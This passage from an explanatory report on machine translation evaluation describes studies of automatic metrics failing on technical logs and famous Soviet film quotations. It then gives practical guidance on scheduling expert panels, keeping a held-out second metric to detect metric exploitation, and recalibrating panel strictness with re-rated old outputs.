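A metric can also fail on new material even when nobody has optimised for it. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, tested this with translations from English into German, Korean and Chinese. They used news, which developers commonly use to train and test metrics, and two kinds of technical text: documents from the European Medicines Agency, and log entries, full of abbreviations and jargon, by shift workers at pharmaceutical and chemical plants.

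Earlier studies had usually changed the translation systems or the annotators along with the material, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the material. Schmidt and colleagues used the same six systems throughout and the same annotators within each language pair. At least two people marked the errors in every translation, producing about 18,800 annotations. The plant logs were much harder to translate than the news. Their translations scored an average of 65 out of 100, compared with 84 for the news, and had nearly twice as many errors per segment.

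The gap between the metrics and human annotators became clearer when Schmidt and colleagues averaged ratings. On single segments, the metrics' agreement with an annotator reached 0.69 and was often within 0.04 of the agreement between two annotators. Noise in single ratings lowers both kinds of agreement equally and can hide the difference between them. With averaged ratings, agreement between annotators rose by up to 0.11. On the plant logs it reached 0.96, while the metrics often reached only 0.78 to 0.87 (the upper end is 0.83 in the abstract).

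The metrics also underestimated quality, by up to 0.37 points on a normalised scale. A firm that had set its cut-off using news translations could therefore reject many acceptable translations of technical text. These problems were largest for metrics trained on human ratings, such as xCOMET, and smaller for a language-model judge.

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, had already found a weakness in trained metrics on biomedical text in 11 language pairs. Schmidt and colleagues criticise that study, partly for assuming that BLEU works equally well on all material. Both studies found problems with trained metrics despite their different designs, so that finding is fairly secure. The size of the drop on plant logs is less certain. The logs are confidential, so nobody else can repeat that test. The German annotators were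 students with experience of language annotation, not chemical workers, so they could agree closely and still miss errors that a plant operator would notice.

### Metrics on famous film quotations

Sometimes the new material looks ordinary but contains a few passages that matter far more than the rest. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) studied 71 lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote in conversation. They took the lines from online polls in which 264 to 530 people per film had named their favourites. Language models translated the full subtitles into English, Galician and Spanish.

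In one scene, a kindergarten director playing the wolf in a children's show introduces himself with a menacing rhyme about piglets. Claude Opus 5.5 translated the meaning correctly but lost the rhyme and most of the joke. When the model also received a short explanation of why the line is difficult, it produced a rhyming couplet. The approved reference translation doesn't rhyme, so a metric that rewards similarity to the reference might well score the better version lower.

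Neural metrics that don't use a reference failed to track how people judged the translations of these lines, even when they scored the famous lines alone. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier work in which such metrics preferred literal translations of idioms to idiomatic ones, and a similar preference may have contributed here. In scores for a whole film, the small number of jokes may also have contributed. If 10 lines out of 1,000 improve by 50 points each, the average rises by only half a point.

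A language model that judged the whole translation also failed to track the human ratings. An automatic judge did track them when it was given the explanation and the reference and scored each line separately. Some of this agreement comes from the human evaluation using the same error scheme. Even so, the method is useful for other material. A law firm could ask clients which clauses matter most to them and write a short note on each for the judge. The firm would need to ask the clients because software that estimates translation difficulty didn't find the famous lines.

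### When to set up a new panel

The following schedule links each new review to a change that could affect the metric. Calendar dates alone are a poor guide because a metric can stop working the day a supplier changes its training.

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| A supplier trains on the metric or a similar one, or uses it to choose outputs | Have experts rate all the systems under comparison |
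| The firm has a new type of document, language variety or group of users | Have an expert read ten outputs of each new kind, then set up a panel |
| The judge runs on a new model, or someone has edited its prompt | Score old outputs again, and set up a panel if the scores or the ranking change |
| The systems are now much closer in quality | Have experts rate more outputs from the leading systems |
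| Scores have risen, but correction times or complaints haven't fallen | Have experts rate recent outputs |
| None of these has happened for a year | Run a small panel anyway |

Suppliers don't always disclose how they train their systems, so the buyer should ask, and should assume that any well-known public metric influenced the training. A yearly panel is sensible for the same reason, even when nothing seems to have changed.

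The metric needs rechecking when the systems being compared become more similar in quality, even if its errors are no larger than before. If the metric's average error for a system has a standard deviation of 5 points and the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between metric and quality is 0.89. If the weaker systems disappear and the standard deviation of quality falls to 2.5 points, the correlation drops to 0.45.

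A new panel can often be small. Suppose the differences between metric and expert scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the metric now overrates one system by 10 points relative to another, the organiser needs about 63 rated outputs from each. For Egyptian Arabic, the language-model judges overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT by more than 70 points, so a native speaker would have noticed the problem after a few paragraphs. When expert time is short, it is therefore better to check a few outputs of every new kind before rating many of one kind.

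### Keeping one metric out of development

Between panels, a second metric can give early warning if nobody uses it to train a model, revise a prompt or choose an output. In the example with 100 candidates, the score used for selection rises by 12.5 points and true quality by 4.5. A second metric on the same scale, with independent errors, would also rise by about 4.5. A much larger gain on the first metric than on the second is a sign that the system is exploiting errors in the first.

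The warning is weaker if the two metrics make similar errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread, the second metric rises by 4.5 + 0.5 × 8.0, or 8.5 points, and much of the inflation goes unnoticed. A larger or newer version of the same metric is therefore a bad choice for the second metric, as the two versions of XCOMET at WMT illustrate. A firm that develops with a trained metric could hold back an overlap metric such as chrF, and one that develops with a language-model judge could hold back a judge from another model family with separately written criteria.

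The second metric must also track expert ratings reasonably well, or its warnings will mean little. Its scores and test material should stay private. If the firm keeps rejecting versions until the second metric improves, it is selecting on that metric too and needs a new one.

### Old outputs to rate again

If a new panel gives lower ratings than the last one, the systems may have got worse or the experts may have become stricter. The organiser can tell which by mixing some outputs from the previous round with the new ones, without marking which are old. If the old outputs averaged 3.8 in the previous round and 3.5 now, the new panel is about 0.3 points stricter, and a new system averaging 3.9 would have got about 4.2 from the previous panel. WMT did something similar within a single year, when every annotator for a language completed the same control task so that the organisers could compare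 their strictness and reliability.

The old outputs should be a random sample of those the previous panel rated. Outputs chosen for their low ratings would tend to be rated higher the second time, because a very low rating is usually partly due to chance. If ratings have a reliability of 0.40 and the chosen outputs were 2 points below average, they would be only about 0.8 points below average when experts rate them again. The panel would then seem to have become 1.2 points more lenient, even though its standards hadn't changed. With a random sample of 40 outputs, and a standard deviation of 1 point in the change between the two ratings, the standard error of the estimated shift is 0.16 points.

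Outputs on which the metric and the previous panel disagreed are also worth rechecking, because they show whether a revised metric has fixed its old mistakes. The organiser should analyse them separately from the random sample, and should also run the current metric on all the old outputs and compare the results with the stored scores. If the scores have changed but the experts' ratings haven't, the change is in the metric.
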